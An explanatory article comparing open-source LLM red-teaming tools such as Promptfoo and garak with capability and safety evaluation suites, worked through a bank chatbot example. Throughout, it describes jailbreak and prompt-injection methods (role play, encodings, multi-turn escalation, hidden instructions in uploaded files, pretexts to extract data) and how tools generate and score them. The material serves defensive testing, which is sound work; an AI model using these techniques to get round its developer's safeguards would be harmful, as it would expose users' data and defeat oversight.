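# Red-team test generation in open-source evaluation tools, compared with capability and safety evaluation suites

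## Red-team tools, safety suites and capability suites

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that produce text, code or commands in reply to instructions in ordinary language. Companies build customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and other applications on them, and test these applications before and after release. Some tests measure how well an application does its job, while others check what a hostile user could make it do or reveal.

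Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. Security specialists did this by hand long before chatbots existed, and many still do. Open-source software now automates much of this work for AI systems. A red-team tool produces adversarial inputs (inputs designed to cause a failure), sends them to the system and judges the replies.

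Evaluation suites work more like exams. A capability suite is a set of tasks that measures how well a model can, for example, solve mathematics problems, repair software or answer questions about a document. A safety suite measures harmful behaviour, dangerous abilities or resistance to misuse. The term "safety suite" covers both sets of tasks and the frameworks that run them. Practitioners call any such test an evaluation, or "eval".

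### Basic terms

The *target* is the model, application or agent under test. A model is the LLM on its own. An application wraps the model in a company's own instructions, documents and filters, and an agent can also act, for instance by looking up an account or sending an email. The same model can do well on its own and badly inside an application, or the reverse, so it matters which one a test covers.

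A *test case* is one input, or one scripted conversation, together with a criterion for failure. The *judge* applies that criterion to the target's reply. It can be a simple check, such as a search for a full card number, or a language model that decides whether the reply breaks a rule written in plain English.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. Common methods include role play, encoding a request to hide key words from a filter, and approaching the forbidden subject gradually over many messages. *Prompt injection* exploits the fact that an LLM receives its developer's instructions and everyone else's text in the same stream, so an attacker can write text that competes with those instructions. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker plants hostile instructions in material the target reads, such as a web page, a file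 or a tool's output, without interacting with the system directly.

The usual summary figure for a batch of attacks is the *attack success rate*:

ASR = successes / attacks

If the judge counts 12 successes among 200 attacks, the attack success rate (ASR) is 6%. Each success is a failure by the target, so a lower ASR is better, but the rate also depends on the judge, the choice of attacks and the number of tries each attack gets.

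### One chatbot, three tests

Giskard, a company with an open-source testing library of the same name, opens its documentation with an example of a support chatbot for a retail bank. Customers can ask the chatbot about their accounts, cards, payments and disputed transactions. The bank forbids it to give investment advice or reveal one customer's data to another. Suppose the bank also lets it look up the logged-in customer's account and read files that customers upload, such as a receipt for a disputed payment.

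A capability suite for this chatbot would be a list of banking questions with known answers. For example, one of Giskard's sample policies gives customers 120 days to report a disputed card transaction, so the suite could include a question about the deadline and record how often the chatbot answers it correctly. If the chatbot scores 92 out of 100, the bank can expect roughly that rate of correct answers in use, provided that the 100 questions resemble the ones customers ask. The bank would have to write most of these questions itself, because published suites test more general skills. The introductory example in *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for running evaluations, uses very short stories in which people move objects between rooms, each with a question about where an object was or where somebody will look for it. A good result on that test may help the bank choose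 a model, but it is no evidence that the finished chatbot will state the rules on disputes correctly.

A safety suite sends the chatbot a fixed set of harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud, malware or weapons. Every system gets the same requests, so the bank can compare two models before it picks one. But the set covers few of the bank's own concerns. A model that refuses every question about weapons may still reveal a customer's balance to someone else, because asking for an account balance is harmful only when the wrong person does it.

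A red-team tool can write attacks for this chatbot from a description of what it does and must not do. In one test case, a user might pose as a bank employee and request another customer's recent payments. Another might spend a dozen messages moving gradually from general questions about saving towards a recommendation of the bank's equity fund. A third might hide an instruction in an uploaded receipt to see whether the chatbot follows it instead of the bank's rules. The judge then checks the chatbot's replies for someone else's data or investment advice. Giskard tells its users that the scan will attack the constraints they write into the description. The bank should therefore write out its rules in full, since the scan may never test a rule that the description omits.

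### Six open-source projects

These projects range from attack tools to a general evaluation framework.

- Promptfoo, now part of OpenAI, is a command-line program and library for evaluating and red-teaming LLM applications, at version 0.125.1 of 25 October 2026 according to a comparison site, in Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026).
- NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* had more than 190 probes, components that each send prompts meant to provoke a particular kind of failure, at version 0.18.0 in early December 2026.
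- Microsoft's *PyRIT*, the Python Risk Identification Tool, is a toolkit from the company's AI Red Team for automated scans, attacks that adapt over several turns and human-led testing, at version 1.2.1 in early December 2026.
- Giskard's *Evals, Red Teaming and Test Generation for Agentic Systems* is the Python library behind the bank example, at version 3.0.1 in late November 2026.
- Confident AI's *The LLM Red Teaming Framework*, or DeepTeam, combines more than 50 types of weakness with more than 20 methods of attack, at version 1.0.9 in August 2026.
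- Inspect, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, runs evaluations of models and agents; the UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) has version 0.3.287 on 31 October, and Agent Security Index lists 0.3.288 a week later.

These details go out of date quickly, so a probe count or default setting means little without its date. Agent Security Index listed garak at version 0.17.1 and PyRIT at 1.1.0 on 9 November, and both had newer versions within a month.

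The projects also use different terms. Giskard calls a test case a "scenario" and its criterion a "check". Garak calls the judge a "detector". Its "generator" is the connection to the system under test, though a newcomer could easily take it for the part that generates attacks. In Inspect, "target" means the correct answer or grading guidance stored with each question, while in garak and Giskard it means the system under test.

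The term "prompt injection" is used even more loosely. Giskard's example is attempts to make a chatbot leak its instructions. Confident AI describes injections that get around a model's restrictions, which comes close to the definition of a jailbreak, and NVIDIA includes attacks that rely on unusual text encodings. A bank that ran all three tools could get three "prompt injection" results that cover rather different attacks.

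### Measuring and searching

OpenAI's developer documentation page *Red teaming* distinguishes evals from red teaming by purpose. Evals measure "whether an AI system behaves as intended", while red teaming probes the same system under "adversarial, abusive, or unexpected inputs" and so may expose misuse and high-risk interactions that ordinary quality tests miss. OpenAI adds that mature testing programmes often use both. The company has a commercial interest in red teaming, since it owns Promptfoo, which the page recommends, and sells a managed red-teaming service to large customers. However, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), written for Dreadnode, a competing vendor of red-team software, describes the field in much the same way. It credits suites such as HarmBench, a 2024 framework for testing resistance to attack, with consistent measurement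 across methods of attack and defence, and contrasts that with the practical work of conducting a red-team assessment.

The two purposes call for different ways of running a test. Someone running a suite fixes the tasks in advance, gives them all to the system and reports the proportion it got right, so one wrong answer in a thousand hardly changes the score. In a red-team search, one successful attack can be the whole result. If a sequence of messages makes the bank's chatbot reveal a stranger's payments, the bank has to fix that, however many tries the tool needed to find it.

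Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes a procedure for finding vulnerabilities. The software sends an attack to the target and evaluates the reply. If it detects no vulnerability, it generates a follow-up that takes the earlier attempts into account, and continues until it finds a vulnerability or reaches the maximum number of attempts. Because the software keeps revising its attacks until one works, a successful attack should not be reported as typical of the target's behavior. The method does suit a search for weaknesses, since real attackers also learn from refusals.

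A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The chatbot may be robust, or the search may not have been thorough enough, which is partly a matter of budget. Giskard's bank example caps the scan at ten test cases. According to Giskard, an uncapped scan is more thorough but makes more calls to a language model than most people want on a first run. Ten failed attacks are weak evidence of safety. Ten banking questions would also be a thin capability test, but if the bank had drawn them at random from real questions, it could at least put a margin of error on the score.

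The same caution applies to a high ASR. Dheekonda and colleagues attacked Meta's Llama Scout and report a success rate of about 85%. Their main method was Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which a language model writes several variants of an attack, drops the weak ones and develops the rest. They also added transforms that disguise or reframe the request. The 85% is the share of these strengthened attacks that succeeded, so Llama Scout would not necessarily comply with 85% of plain harmful requests from ordinary users.

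Readers also need to check whether a tool reports acceptable replies or successful attacks. Each row of garak's output ends with the number of acceptable replies and the total number of replies. As of December 2026, garak requests five replies to every prompt by default, so 100 prompts produce 500 replies, and a row ending in 470/500 corresponds to an ASR of 6% if each reply counts as one attack. garak still marks that row as a failure, as it does any row with at least one bad reply. Confident AI's DeepTeam scores each reply 0 or 1 and reports the share of ones as the passing rate. For both tools, the ASR is 100% minus the pass rate.

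### Where the categories overlap

Although their purposes differ, red-team tools and evaluation suites overlap as software. Promptfoo runs ordinary evaluations, side-by-side model comparisons and red-team scans in one program. When OpenAI announced its purchase of Promptfoo, it described the open-source project as a tool for both evaluating and red-teaming LLM applications. DeepTeam runs on top of DeepEval, an evaluation framework.

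Giskard's library has one scan for each purpose, and the bank could run both on the same chatbot. Giskard uses the same machinery for both, with hostile inputs for red teaming. The vulnerability scan generates attacks and reports the ones that succeed. The quality scan generates innocent questions from the bank's policy documents and compares the chatbot's replies with those documents. This can catch an invented policy or a refusal to answer a question that the documents cover.

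Whether a tool needs a prepared dataset is therefore a popular but unreliable way to tell red teaming from evaluation. Confident AI says that red teaming, unlike traditional evaluation, needs no prepared dataset, because the software generates attacks for whichever weaknesses the user selects. This is a fair description of its tool DeepTeam. But Giskard's quality scan also generates its questions, and it is not an attack. Some red-team tools also use prepared prompts. Giskard supplies a built-in dataset of injection attacks with its vulnerability scan, and NVIDIA's garak has modules named after the published prompt collections Do-Not-Answer and RealToxicityPrompts. A garak run limited to those modules looks much like a safety suite. Garak also includes probes for failures that need no attacker, such as a coding assistant recommending a software package that does not exist.

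Some suites also contain attacks. HarmBench tests models against a range of attack methods under the same conditions. AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich, is a benchmark for prompt-injection attacks on agents and defences against them. Both use attacks for measurement, and researchers can run the same set against several systems and compare the results. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for large language model evaluations, can serve either purpose. In June 2026 it came with more than 200 ready-made evaluations, but a user can also load a file of hostile requests and have Inspect score the replies. The meaning of that score depends on how the user chose the requests and whether every system under comparison received the same ones.

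## Generating test cases from a description of the application

In Promptfoo, the user describes the application in a configuration file, and a language model (the attacker model) turns the description into test cases. According to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*, one command generates the cases, and another generates them and sends them to the target. A bank, for example, could use the first command to review the attacks before its chatbot receives any.

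### Purpose and plugins

The most important input is the *purpose*, a plain-language description of the application that both the attacker model and the judge receive. Promptfoo's *Attack Generation* gives "a customer service chatbot for a software company" as an example of a purpose that is too vague. A better one describes who the user is, which data and actions that user is allowed or denied, and which systems the application can reach.

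The bank's purpose would state that the user is a logged-in customer, list the records and uploads the chatbot can read, and set out the bank's two prohibitions. These details let the attacker model write a plausible request for another customer's card payments instead of guessing what the chatbot can access.

In a small trial described in NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), a security consultant built a deliberately weak chatbot that could check the weather, fetch company documents and send email. Ordinary users were supposed to be able to check only the weather, but no code enforced this. A short text before each message gave the user's role, and the model had to apply the restriction itself. Promptfoo's access-control plugins wrote requests that named the document tool and an invented file, each with an everyday reason for needing the file. The chatbot refused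 a supposed traveller who could not log in to the document system, but it gave a supposed new colleague in procurement what it presented as the contents of a file of contract rates. A standard set of harmful requests would not contain either attack, because both make sense only for this application.

A *plugin* generates test cases for one type of weakness and supplies the criterion for judging them. Users can also write their own plugins. One template describes the kind of attack the attacker model should write, and a second contains the criterion, which Promptfoo applies to every case the plugin generates. In June 2026, Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* listed 157 plugins, on subjects including hate speech, database attacks and housing discrimination. Many do not apply to a given target. A model on its own has no customer database, so Promptfoo advises against running access-control tests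 on it.

The bank might choose these eight, counting each of its own policies as a plugin:

| Plugin | What its test cases would attempt | Who can generate the attacks (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Custom Policy: investments | Get a recommendation to buy or sell an investment | User's own model |
| Custom Policy: disputes | Get a promise to accept a dispute after the 120-day deadline | User's own model |
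| Unauthorized Data Access | Open another customer's account record | Promptfoo's service only |
| PII via Social Engineering | Obtain personal data under a false identity or pretext | User's own model |
| Indirect Prompt Injection | Make the chatbot obey text in an uploaded receipt | Promptfoo's service only |
| Financial Services Impartiality | Get unauthorised financial advice or help with a transaction | Promptfoo's service only |
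| Hallucination | Get an invented fee, rule or product | User's own model |
| Prompt Extraction | Make the chatbot reveal its hidden instructions | User's own model |

### Policies, contexts and languages

The two custom policies cover rules too specific for a general catalogue. The user writes a rule in plain language, and the attacker model writes cases meant to break it. Promptfoo recommends writing one rule per policy and stating the protected action or data and any exceptions. It also suggests adding the excuses and loopholes that users are likely to try. "Be careful about investments" would be a worse policy than one that forbids the chatbot to recommend buying, holding or selling any investment but allows factual descriptions of the bank's funds. Without that exception, the judge might fail a chatbot for explaining what an equity fund is.

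Promptfoo's own banking examples are just as specific. One forbids a chatbot from mentioning a customer's credit score in a conversation about their credit card. Another forbids it from using someone's writing style to guess whether they are likely to commit fraud. A company that already knows the exact request it is worried about can supply the wording through a separate plugin, Custom Prompts, which creates one base test case from each prompt.

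The right reply can also depend on who is asking. A logged-in customer may see their own balance, but an anonymous visitor to the bank's website should not see any balance. Promptfoo handles such differences with *contexts*, each representing one user role or state of the application, and generates a separate set of test cases for each context. It can also pass variables, such as a saved login session, so that the target is in the right state for the attack.

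A context's purpose replaces the general purpose instead of adding to it. If the bank writes only that the visitor has not logged in, the attacker model and the judge don't receive the rest of the description for that context, including the ban on revealing other people's data. The bank should therefore repeat its rules in every context.

Promptfoo writes test cases in English by default, or in each language the user lists. It recommends including languages with little training data, such as Bengali, Swahili or Javanese, because attacks that fail in English often work in them. The user can also give the attacker model general instructions that apply to every plugin. For a financial services application, for example, Promptfoo suggests asking for realistic banking scenarios and a focus on account access, card-data rules and transaction security. Individual plugins also accept sample attacks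 and requirements for tone or style.

### Plugins that use published datasets

Eleven of the 157 plugins draw on published collections of prompts. One uses HarmBench and another uses BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labeled for harmful content. Promptfoo describes both as tests of "prompt injection", although they consist mainly of harmful requests and questions. Three of the eleven (UnsafeBench, VLGuard and VLSU) test how a model handles images.

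XSTest checks whether a model refuses questions it should answer. Many of its questions only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. It is useful alongside the other plugins because a chatbot that refused every request would pass most of them.

Dataset plugins avoid some of the problems of generation. The attacker model does not write the prompts, so errors in its interpretation of the application cannot affect them, and a tester can send the same prompts to two systems. But the prompts do not refer to the bank's customers, funds or disputes policy. Promptfoo's default of five prompts per plugin is also a small sample of HarmBench's several hundred harmful behaviours, so the bank could not present the result as a HarmBench score or compare it with published ones.

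### Giskard and DeepTeam

Giskard adds a step before generating attacks, in which a language model turns the description into a list of requirements that the application should meet. The scan then generates inputs meant to violate them. For the bank, one requirement might be that the chatbot discusses account details only with the account's owner. Each requirement can also serve as the criterion for judging the reply.

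The intermediate list makes the test easier to review, because a compliance officer can read a dozen requirements more quickly than a hundred attacks and may notice a missing requirement. However, the model may infer a rule that the bank never adopted, and the scan would count breaking it as a failure. With Promptfoo, the bank writes its own rules and picks the rest from a catalogue, so invented rules are less likely, but the bank is more likely to leave out a real one.

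DeepTeam works more like Promptfoo. It writes a basic attack for each weakness the user selects, then uses an attack method to disguise or develop that attack. Both tools separate what the attacker wants from how the attacker asks for it, so the same attempt to obtain a stranger's account balance can be a plain question, an encoded message or a long conversation.

### How many test cases the bank gets

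As of July 2026, Promptfoo generates five test cases per plugin by default, so the bank's eight plugins give 40 base cases. *Strategies* then add more cases by rewriting the base cases or changing how they reach the target. The two default attack strategies are Composite Jailbreaks, which combines several known jailbreak techniques in one prompt, and Meta-Agent Jailbreaks, which tries different approaches in response to the target's replies. According to Promptfoo's *Basic Strategy*, the software keeps the base cases alongside the new ones unless the user turns them off.

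A Promptfoo example file from 2025, available on DagsHub, contains a formula for the total:

test cases = tests per plugin × plugins × (1 + strategies)

For the bank, this gives 5 × 8 × (1 + 2) = 120 test cases. The formula assumes that each strategy produces one variant of each base case, which may no longer be true. In June 2026, Promptfoo's *Composite Jailbreaks Strategy* gave five variations per prompt as the default. If each variation counts as a test case, that strategy adds 200 cases and the total rises to 280.

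The chatbot can receive even more requests. Promptfoo's *Meta-Agent Jailbreaks Strategy* allows up to ten attempts per case by default, but stops early if it succeeds or concludes that the target is secure.

| | Cases, one variant each | Cases, five composite variants | Maximum requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base cases | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Meta-Agent Jailbreaks | 40 | 40 | 400 |
| Composite Jailbreaks | 40 | 200 | 200 |
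| Total, one language | 120 | 280 | 640 |
| Total, two languages | 240 | 560 | 1,280 |

These figures assume that generation never fails and that both strategies apply to all eight plugins, as they do by default. Two contexts would double every number again. If the user limits message length, the numbers could be lower, because Promptfoo discards rewritten attacks that exceed the limit.

The larger totals can make the testing look broader than it is. The strategies start from the base cases, so the 280 English cases still contain only 40 basic attacks, five for each plugin. Five cases can easily miss a weakness. If the chatbot gives in to 10% of the attacks that a plugin could generate, and the cases are independent, the chance that none of the five succeeds is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With 20 cases, the chance falls to about 12%.

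When a run has few test cases, a single verdict can also change the pass rate noticeably. In NVISO's trial, Promptfoo reported that 93.33% of cases passed. The consultant then found a successful attack that the judge had missed, and the pass rate fell to 86.66%. These figures are consistent with a run of 15 cases, the default five for each of three plugins, in which one verdict changes the pass rate by almost seven percentage points. NVISO's stated aim was to cover the chatbot's access control completely, which 15 requests are unlikely to do.

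### Where generation goes wrong

An unclear description of the application's purpose leads to generic attacks and grading errors. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* names an incomplete description as the main cause of false alarms. If the bank's description omits that customers may see their own balances, the judge may treat a correct answer to a logged-in customer as a leak. The bank would then have a high attack success rate even though the application was working correctly.

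Near-duplicates are harder to notice, because the number of test cases stays the same. A language model asked for five attempts to obtain personal data may write five versions of the story about a bank employee. If the chatbot treats them all alike, they amount to one test, and the chance of missing the weakness in the calculation above would be 90% instead of 59%. Asking for 20 cases would not help much if the attacker model kept reusing the same story.

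Similar attacks can still be useful. The two requests that NVISO printed have the same structure, an excuse followed by a request for a named file, yet one failed and the other succeeded. Some repetition therefore helps find wording that the target is sensitive to. The bank needs variety too, which it can increase with sample attacks, different contexts and instructions to use particular kinds of pretext. It also needs to read the cases. In its setup instructions, Promptfoo recommends starting with a narrow scan that someone can inspect, then expanding it.

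The attacker model may also refuse to write attacks, because its safety training can lead it to treat the request as harmful. Promptfoo warns that some providers, including Anthropic, may disable a user's account for generating harmful test cases, and it recommends the default OpenAI model. It also calls the choice of attacker model "extremely important" for the quality of the tests, but its advice on the choice was out of date in July 2026. It recommended a state-of-the-art model "such as GPT 4.1", although the default on the same page was the newer GPT-5.

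If the model playing the attacker refuses to attack, the target can appear to have resisted. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, uses a Claude model as the attacker by default, and its *Red teaming quickstart* warns that this model can decline the role. The software then records an error, so the refusal doesn't count as a success for the target. Strands Agents' *Attack strategies* describes a separate check for such refusals.

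Test cases that contain no real attack lower the reported attack success rate. Suppose two of the bank's 40 base cases succeed, but ten of the others contain only a refusal or a harmless question from the attacker model. The reported rate is 2/40, or 5%, but the rate among the 30 real attacks is 2/30, or 6.7%. Weak attacks also lower the rate, and they are harder for software to detect than refusals because they look like ordinary test cases.

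### What runs on Promptfoo's servers

Promptfoo publishes its code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. However, much of the attack generation runs on the company's servers. The June 2026 list marks more than 110 of the 157 plugins as dependent on these servers. The dataset plugins are among the exceptions.

Promptfoo's project page tells users that evaluations run "100% locally" and that their prompts never leave their machine. Red-team scans, however, can use Promptfoo's servers, and the July 2026 configuration guide contained two conflicting descriptions of the default. According to one passage, the software uses the customer's own OpenAI key and uses Promptfoo's servers only if there is no key. According to another, it uses Promptfoo's servers from the start.

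According to Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*, as of October 2026, Promptfoo's service both generates the attacks and judges the replies if the user has neither an OpenAI key nor a usable login for ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. To generate attacks, the service receives the purpose, the plugin settings and the user's email address. To judge replies, it receives each attack, the target's reply and the criterion. It does not normally receive login details stored on the user's machine, but it can if the user types them into the forms for setting up or testing a target.

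The bank should be particularly careful with the replies, because a successful attack may reveal someone's payments, and remote judging sends the reply to another company. Using a test copy of the chatbot with invented customers would avoid this problem. Promptfoo's command for creating poisoned test documents also uploads the full text of the documents, even if the user has an OpenAI key.

For most other work, an OpenAI key moves generation and judging to the user's own account. The bank's scan still depends on Promptfoo, because three of the eight plugins and both default attack strategies can run only through the company's service. Meta-Agent Jailbreaks adapts to the target's replies, so the service presumably receives them even when the bank uses its own judge.

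The configuration guide describes the custom provider setting as controlling both generation and judging, but Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference* describes it as controlling only judging. A company that must keep its application's description private should therefore check its network traffic before relying on this setting.

Users can turn remote generation off, but Promptfoo cautions that the software can still connect to the network and continues to report usage until the user disables reporting separately. With remote generation off, the bank would keep five of its eight plugins, which gives 25 base cases in English, and lose both default strategies. It could replace the strategies with others that do not require the remote service. In August 2026, Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* listed several, including Crescendo, which escalates a request over a conversation, and a method that explores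 a tree of possible attacks.

Generating attacks locally may also make them worse. Promptfoo describes the quality of local generation as "generally low for most models". It publishes no measurements with this warning, and it has an interest in keeping users on its service, which it also sells to large companies. The claim is still plausible, since Promptfoo says it has optimised the service for varied, high-quality cases, and an ordinary model may refuse to write attacks at all. The bank could check by generating cases for the same plugin locally and through the service, then reading both sets.

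The free edition also has a quota, which Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* listed as 10,000 "probes" a month as of August 2026. In Promptfoo, a probe is a single request to the target, whereas in garak it is a whole module of attacks. In September 2025, Promptfoo's *Open Source Limits* stated that every turn of a conversation counts, that the quota resets on the first of the month, and that the software blocks new scans once the user exceeds it. The quota applies even to users who run their own models. If each two-language scan used the maximum of 1,280 requests, the bank could run it seven times a month, or three times with two contexts. That is enough to test each monthly release, but not every change a developer makes.

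Remote generation also makes a scan harder to repeat. Promptfoo can change the models behind its service without releasing a new version of the program, so the same version and configuration may produce different attacks a month later. To test whether a fix worked, the bank should save the generated cases and rerun them, because with new cases a change in the results could come from the different attacks rather than the fix.

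Companies that need complete isolation can buy an edition that runs everything on their own infrastructure, including the plugins that otherwise depend on Promptfoo's servers.

### Promptfoo under OpenAI

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, a 23-person company that Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo had founded in 2024. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that develop and run AI agents, and to continue the open-source project. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo promised that the tool would remain open source and keep supporting a wide range of models and providers. In November 2026, Agent Security Index still listed the tool with an MIT licence and a free monthly quota.

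Since the purchase, a model developer has owned a tool that companies use to test its rivals' models. Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, an analysis from an investment research company, predicts that some businesses that use models from several developers will see Promptfoo as biased and move to independent vendors. Sacra considers trust the main risk, since Promptfoo still works with competitors' models. The prediction is about buyers' behaviour and is not evidence that Promptfoo's results favour OpenAI.

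Bias could enter through the attacks or through the judge. Anyone can inspect the published code and fork it if OpenAI takes it in an unwelcome direction. But most of the plugins depend on the remote service, which outsiders cannot inspect in the same way. A small change to that service could make attacks more effective against one company's models than another's, without leaving any trace in the public code.

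Composite Jailbreaks can optimise its attacks for GPT, Claude or Llama models, and in June 2026 it defaulted to GPT. A company that compared an OpenAI model with Claude under the default settings would attack both with prompts designed for the OpenAI model. If the optimisation works, this would unfairly make the OpenAI model look worse, even though nobody intended to favour either company.

Confidentiality is a more immediate concern than bias. A business that builds its chatbot on a model from one of OpenAI's rivals and uses the default service now sends its application's description and the model's replies to attacks to a company that OpenAI owns. It can reduce what it shares by running plugins and judging on its own models. To check for bias, it can save one set of test cases, send it to both models it is comparing and have people check a sample of the verdicts. This would reveal whether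 the judge favours one model, but not whether the attacks happen to suit one model's weaknesses. Checking that would require attacks from a second tool.

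## Scanning a model with a fixed library of attacks

NVIDIA's garak can run without any description of the application. It comes with a library of known attacks and sends the same ones to a bank's chatbot, a coding assistant or a bare model. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (*garak*, 2024) modelled it on Nmap, which finds the machines and services on a network by sending packets and analysing the responses. Many published attacks existed only as research code that took a lot of work to run elsewhere, and garak was meant to let non-experts try them on any model.

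### One attempt, from prompt to report

Suppose the bank wants to know whether its chatbot will act on text disguised by an encoding. The tester gives garak the address of a test copy of the chatbot and selects the encoding module. If the tester didn't select a module, garak would run every active probe.

The *generator* connects to the chatbot and handles logins and delays. It can reach a model on the tester's own machine, a commercial model or any web endpoint, so the test can include the filters around the model.

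The *probe* determines what to send and how often. It wraps each prompt in a record called an *attempt* and passes the attempt to the generator, which adds the chatbot's replies. If the tester has switched on a *buff*, the buff changes the prompt before it reaches the generator, for example by paraphrasing or translating it. A buff can turn one prompt into several, which is useful for probes with only a few fixed prompts.

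*Detectors* then check the replies, each for one kind of failure. For an encoded prompt, a detector can check whether the reply contains the decoded text. Others search for phrases that signal a successful jailbreak, use a classifier to recognise toxic language, or check whether a recommended software package exists. Their accuracy varies, and garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains how the project measures it. By default, the *evaluator* counts a detector score of 0.5 or higher as a hit, according to garak's *Scan evaluation*.

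A *harness* coordinates all this. The default one runs the probes in name order and loads the detectors that each probe recommends, according to garak's documentation. The run produces a readable summary, a log of the hits and a full report file. According to garak's *FAQ*, the full file contains every prompt and reply along with the scores, and some detectors use an outside service to judge replies. The bank should therefore check which detectors do this before it scans a chatbot connected to real accounts.

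A hit from the encoding module would show that the chatbot decoded the disguised text. The bank would learn that someone could get a request past a simple keyword filter, but not whether the chatbot would reveal a customer's payments.

### What the library contains

NVIDIA groups the probes into modules by type of weakness. As of December 2026, they include the following:

| Family | What the prompts attempt | Example modules |
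|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Overcome refusals with role play, stock prompts or persistence | dan, grandma, tap, goat |
| Prompt injection | Override the developer's instructions, sometimes with hidden or encoded text | promptinject, latentinjection, encoding |
| Data leakage | Recover training text, personal data or hidden instructions | leakreplay, propile, sysprompt_extraction |
| Harmful content | Produce toxic text or malware | realtoxicityprompts, malwaregen |
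| Misinformation | Produce false claims or names of software packages that do not exist | misleading, packagehallucination |
| Downstream attacks | Put code or control characters in a reply to attack the software that displays it | web_injection, ansiescape |
| Agents and media | Misuse an agent's tools, or deliver an attack as an image or sound | agent_breaker, visual_jailbreak, audio |

Many of these probes are static and send prompts from a prepared list. For example, the dan module uses widely circulated role-play prompts, and grandma puts requests into a story about a dead relative. garak's *Writing a Probe* asks contributors to cite a source for each new probe, preferably an academic paper, otherwise a blog or social media post. The library therefore tends to follow published attacks and is unlikely to include methods that attackers keep to themselves.

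Derczynski and colleagues recognised that a fixed plan can make an audit "brittle" and covers only a small part of what someone could type. They included an adaptive probe in which a model trained on conversations that had made other models fail responds to the target's answers. The tap, goat and agent_breaker modules also use adaptive methods.

Cankurt's *Garak* reports that version 0.15.0 of garak added the GOAT probe, which attacks over several turns, and agent breaker, which tests the tools available to an agent. The same release added a probe for extracting hidden instructions and a new detector for refusals. *Garak Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, dates that version to May 2026, version 0.16.0 to August and 0.17.0 to September. Version 0.17.0 added tags that group results by the risk categories of the EU's AI Act, which makes the report easier for a compliance team to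 use but does not strengthen the attacks.

Agent breaker, garak's probe for agents, is off by default, according to the tool's reference page. A standard scan of an agent therefore does not run it unless someone selects it by name.

### Encodings, substitutions and templates

Varying an attack takes the least compute when a fixed rule rewrites it. Some of garak's probes and buffs do this, and Promptfoo offers similar rewriting as "static strategies". These rewrites use no attacker model, so the same input always gives the same output.

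ROT13, for example, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "balance" becomes "onynapr". Leetspeak replaces letters with similar-looking digits and can turn "balance" into "b4l4nc3". Homoglyphs are characters from other alphabets that look like ordinary letters, so a word written with them looks unchanged to a reader but fails a character-by-character match with the original. Other strategies turn the text into speech or an image. Templates leave the request readable and surround it with a well-known jailbreak prompt.

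An encoded prompt can get past a filter that cannot decode it, but the attack works only if the model can. A weak model may therefore pass an encoding test only because it cannot decode the prompt. In an example on NVIDIA's project page, ChatGPT was much more susceptible to encoded prompts than an older GPT-3 model, which was vulnerable to only two of the encodings, probably because it could not decode the others. For the same reason, the bank's encoding results could get worse if it upgrades to a more capable model.

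Promptfoo describes static strategies as cheap but "easy to detect and often patched in the foundation models". In early 2026, it listed an increase in attack success rate (ASR) of 20–30% for most of them and no more than 5% for two, one of which hides text inside emoji. It listed 60–80% for Composite Jailbreaks and 70–90% for Meta-Agent Jailbreaks, two of the three strategies it recommended by default at the time. Promptfoo does not explain in its list how it obtained these numbers or whether they are percentage points. If the ASR without rewriting is 10%, an increase of 20% could bring it to either 30% or 12%. The figures are at most a rough guide to which strategies to try first.

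Users can also chain strategies, for example by applying Base64 and then ROT13. Chaining makes the request harder for a filter to recognise, but it also gives the target model more to decode, so a chained attack is not necessarily stronger.

### What the scores mean

Garak's FAQ answers "No" to the question of whether its results have scientific validity. A higher pass rate is better, but rates from different probes are not comparable. If the bank's chatbot passes 94% of encoding tests and 90% of malware tests, the encoding attacks may have been easier to resist.

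The pass rate also hides how the failures are distributed. Take the earlier example of 100 prompts and 500 replies, 470 of them acceptable. The 30 bad replies could come from six prompts that worked every time or from 30 prompts that each worked once. garak's *Reporting* describes a measure called hit@k, which estimates the chance that at least one of k replies to the same prompt is a hit. For a prompt with n replies and c hits, the standard estimator is:

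hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. The software averages the result over all prompts. Both chatbots have a hit@1 of 6%, the same as their ordinary ASR. But hit@5 is 6% for the chatbot whose failures all come from six prompts and 30% for the one whose failures are spread over 30, so the second is weaker against an attacker who can try each prompt several times.

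When there are at least 30 replies, the report also gives a confidence interval for the ASR, at the 95% level by default. The interval reflects sampling uncertainty, not how closely the library resembles the attacks that the bank's customers or criminals will try.

For context, garak compares the target with a set of reference models:

Z = (target's pass rate − reference models' mean pass rate) / reference models' standard deviation

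Suppose the reference models pass a probe 80% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A chatbot that passes 94% of the time has a Z-score of +1.4, which garak classes as much better than average. If the reference models instead average 98% with a standard deviation of two points, the same chatbot has a Z-score of −2, which is much worse than average. Because the Z-score is relative to the reference models, a chatbot can have a high pass rate and still score poorly, or score well despite a serious weakness that most models share.

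garak's *Calibration* calls for recent reference models of various sizes, with no more than two from any provider and preferably with public weights. An above-average score is therefore not evidence that the bank's chatbot would beat the leading proprietary models.

The software converts pass rates and Z-scores into grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). It can also combine these grades into one number, called TBSA in garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation*. The calculation takes the lower of the two grades for each probe-detector pair, then finds the harmonic mean, an average that gives low values extra weight, for each of the two most important tiers of probes. The top tier counts twice as much as the second.

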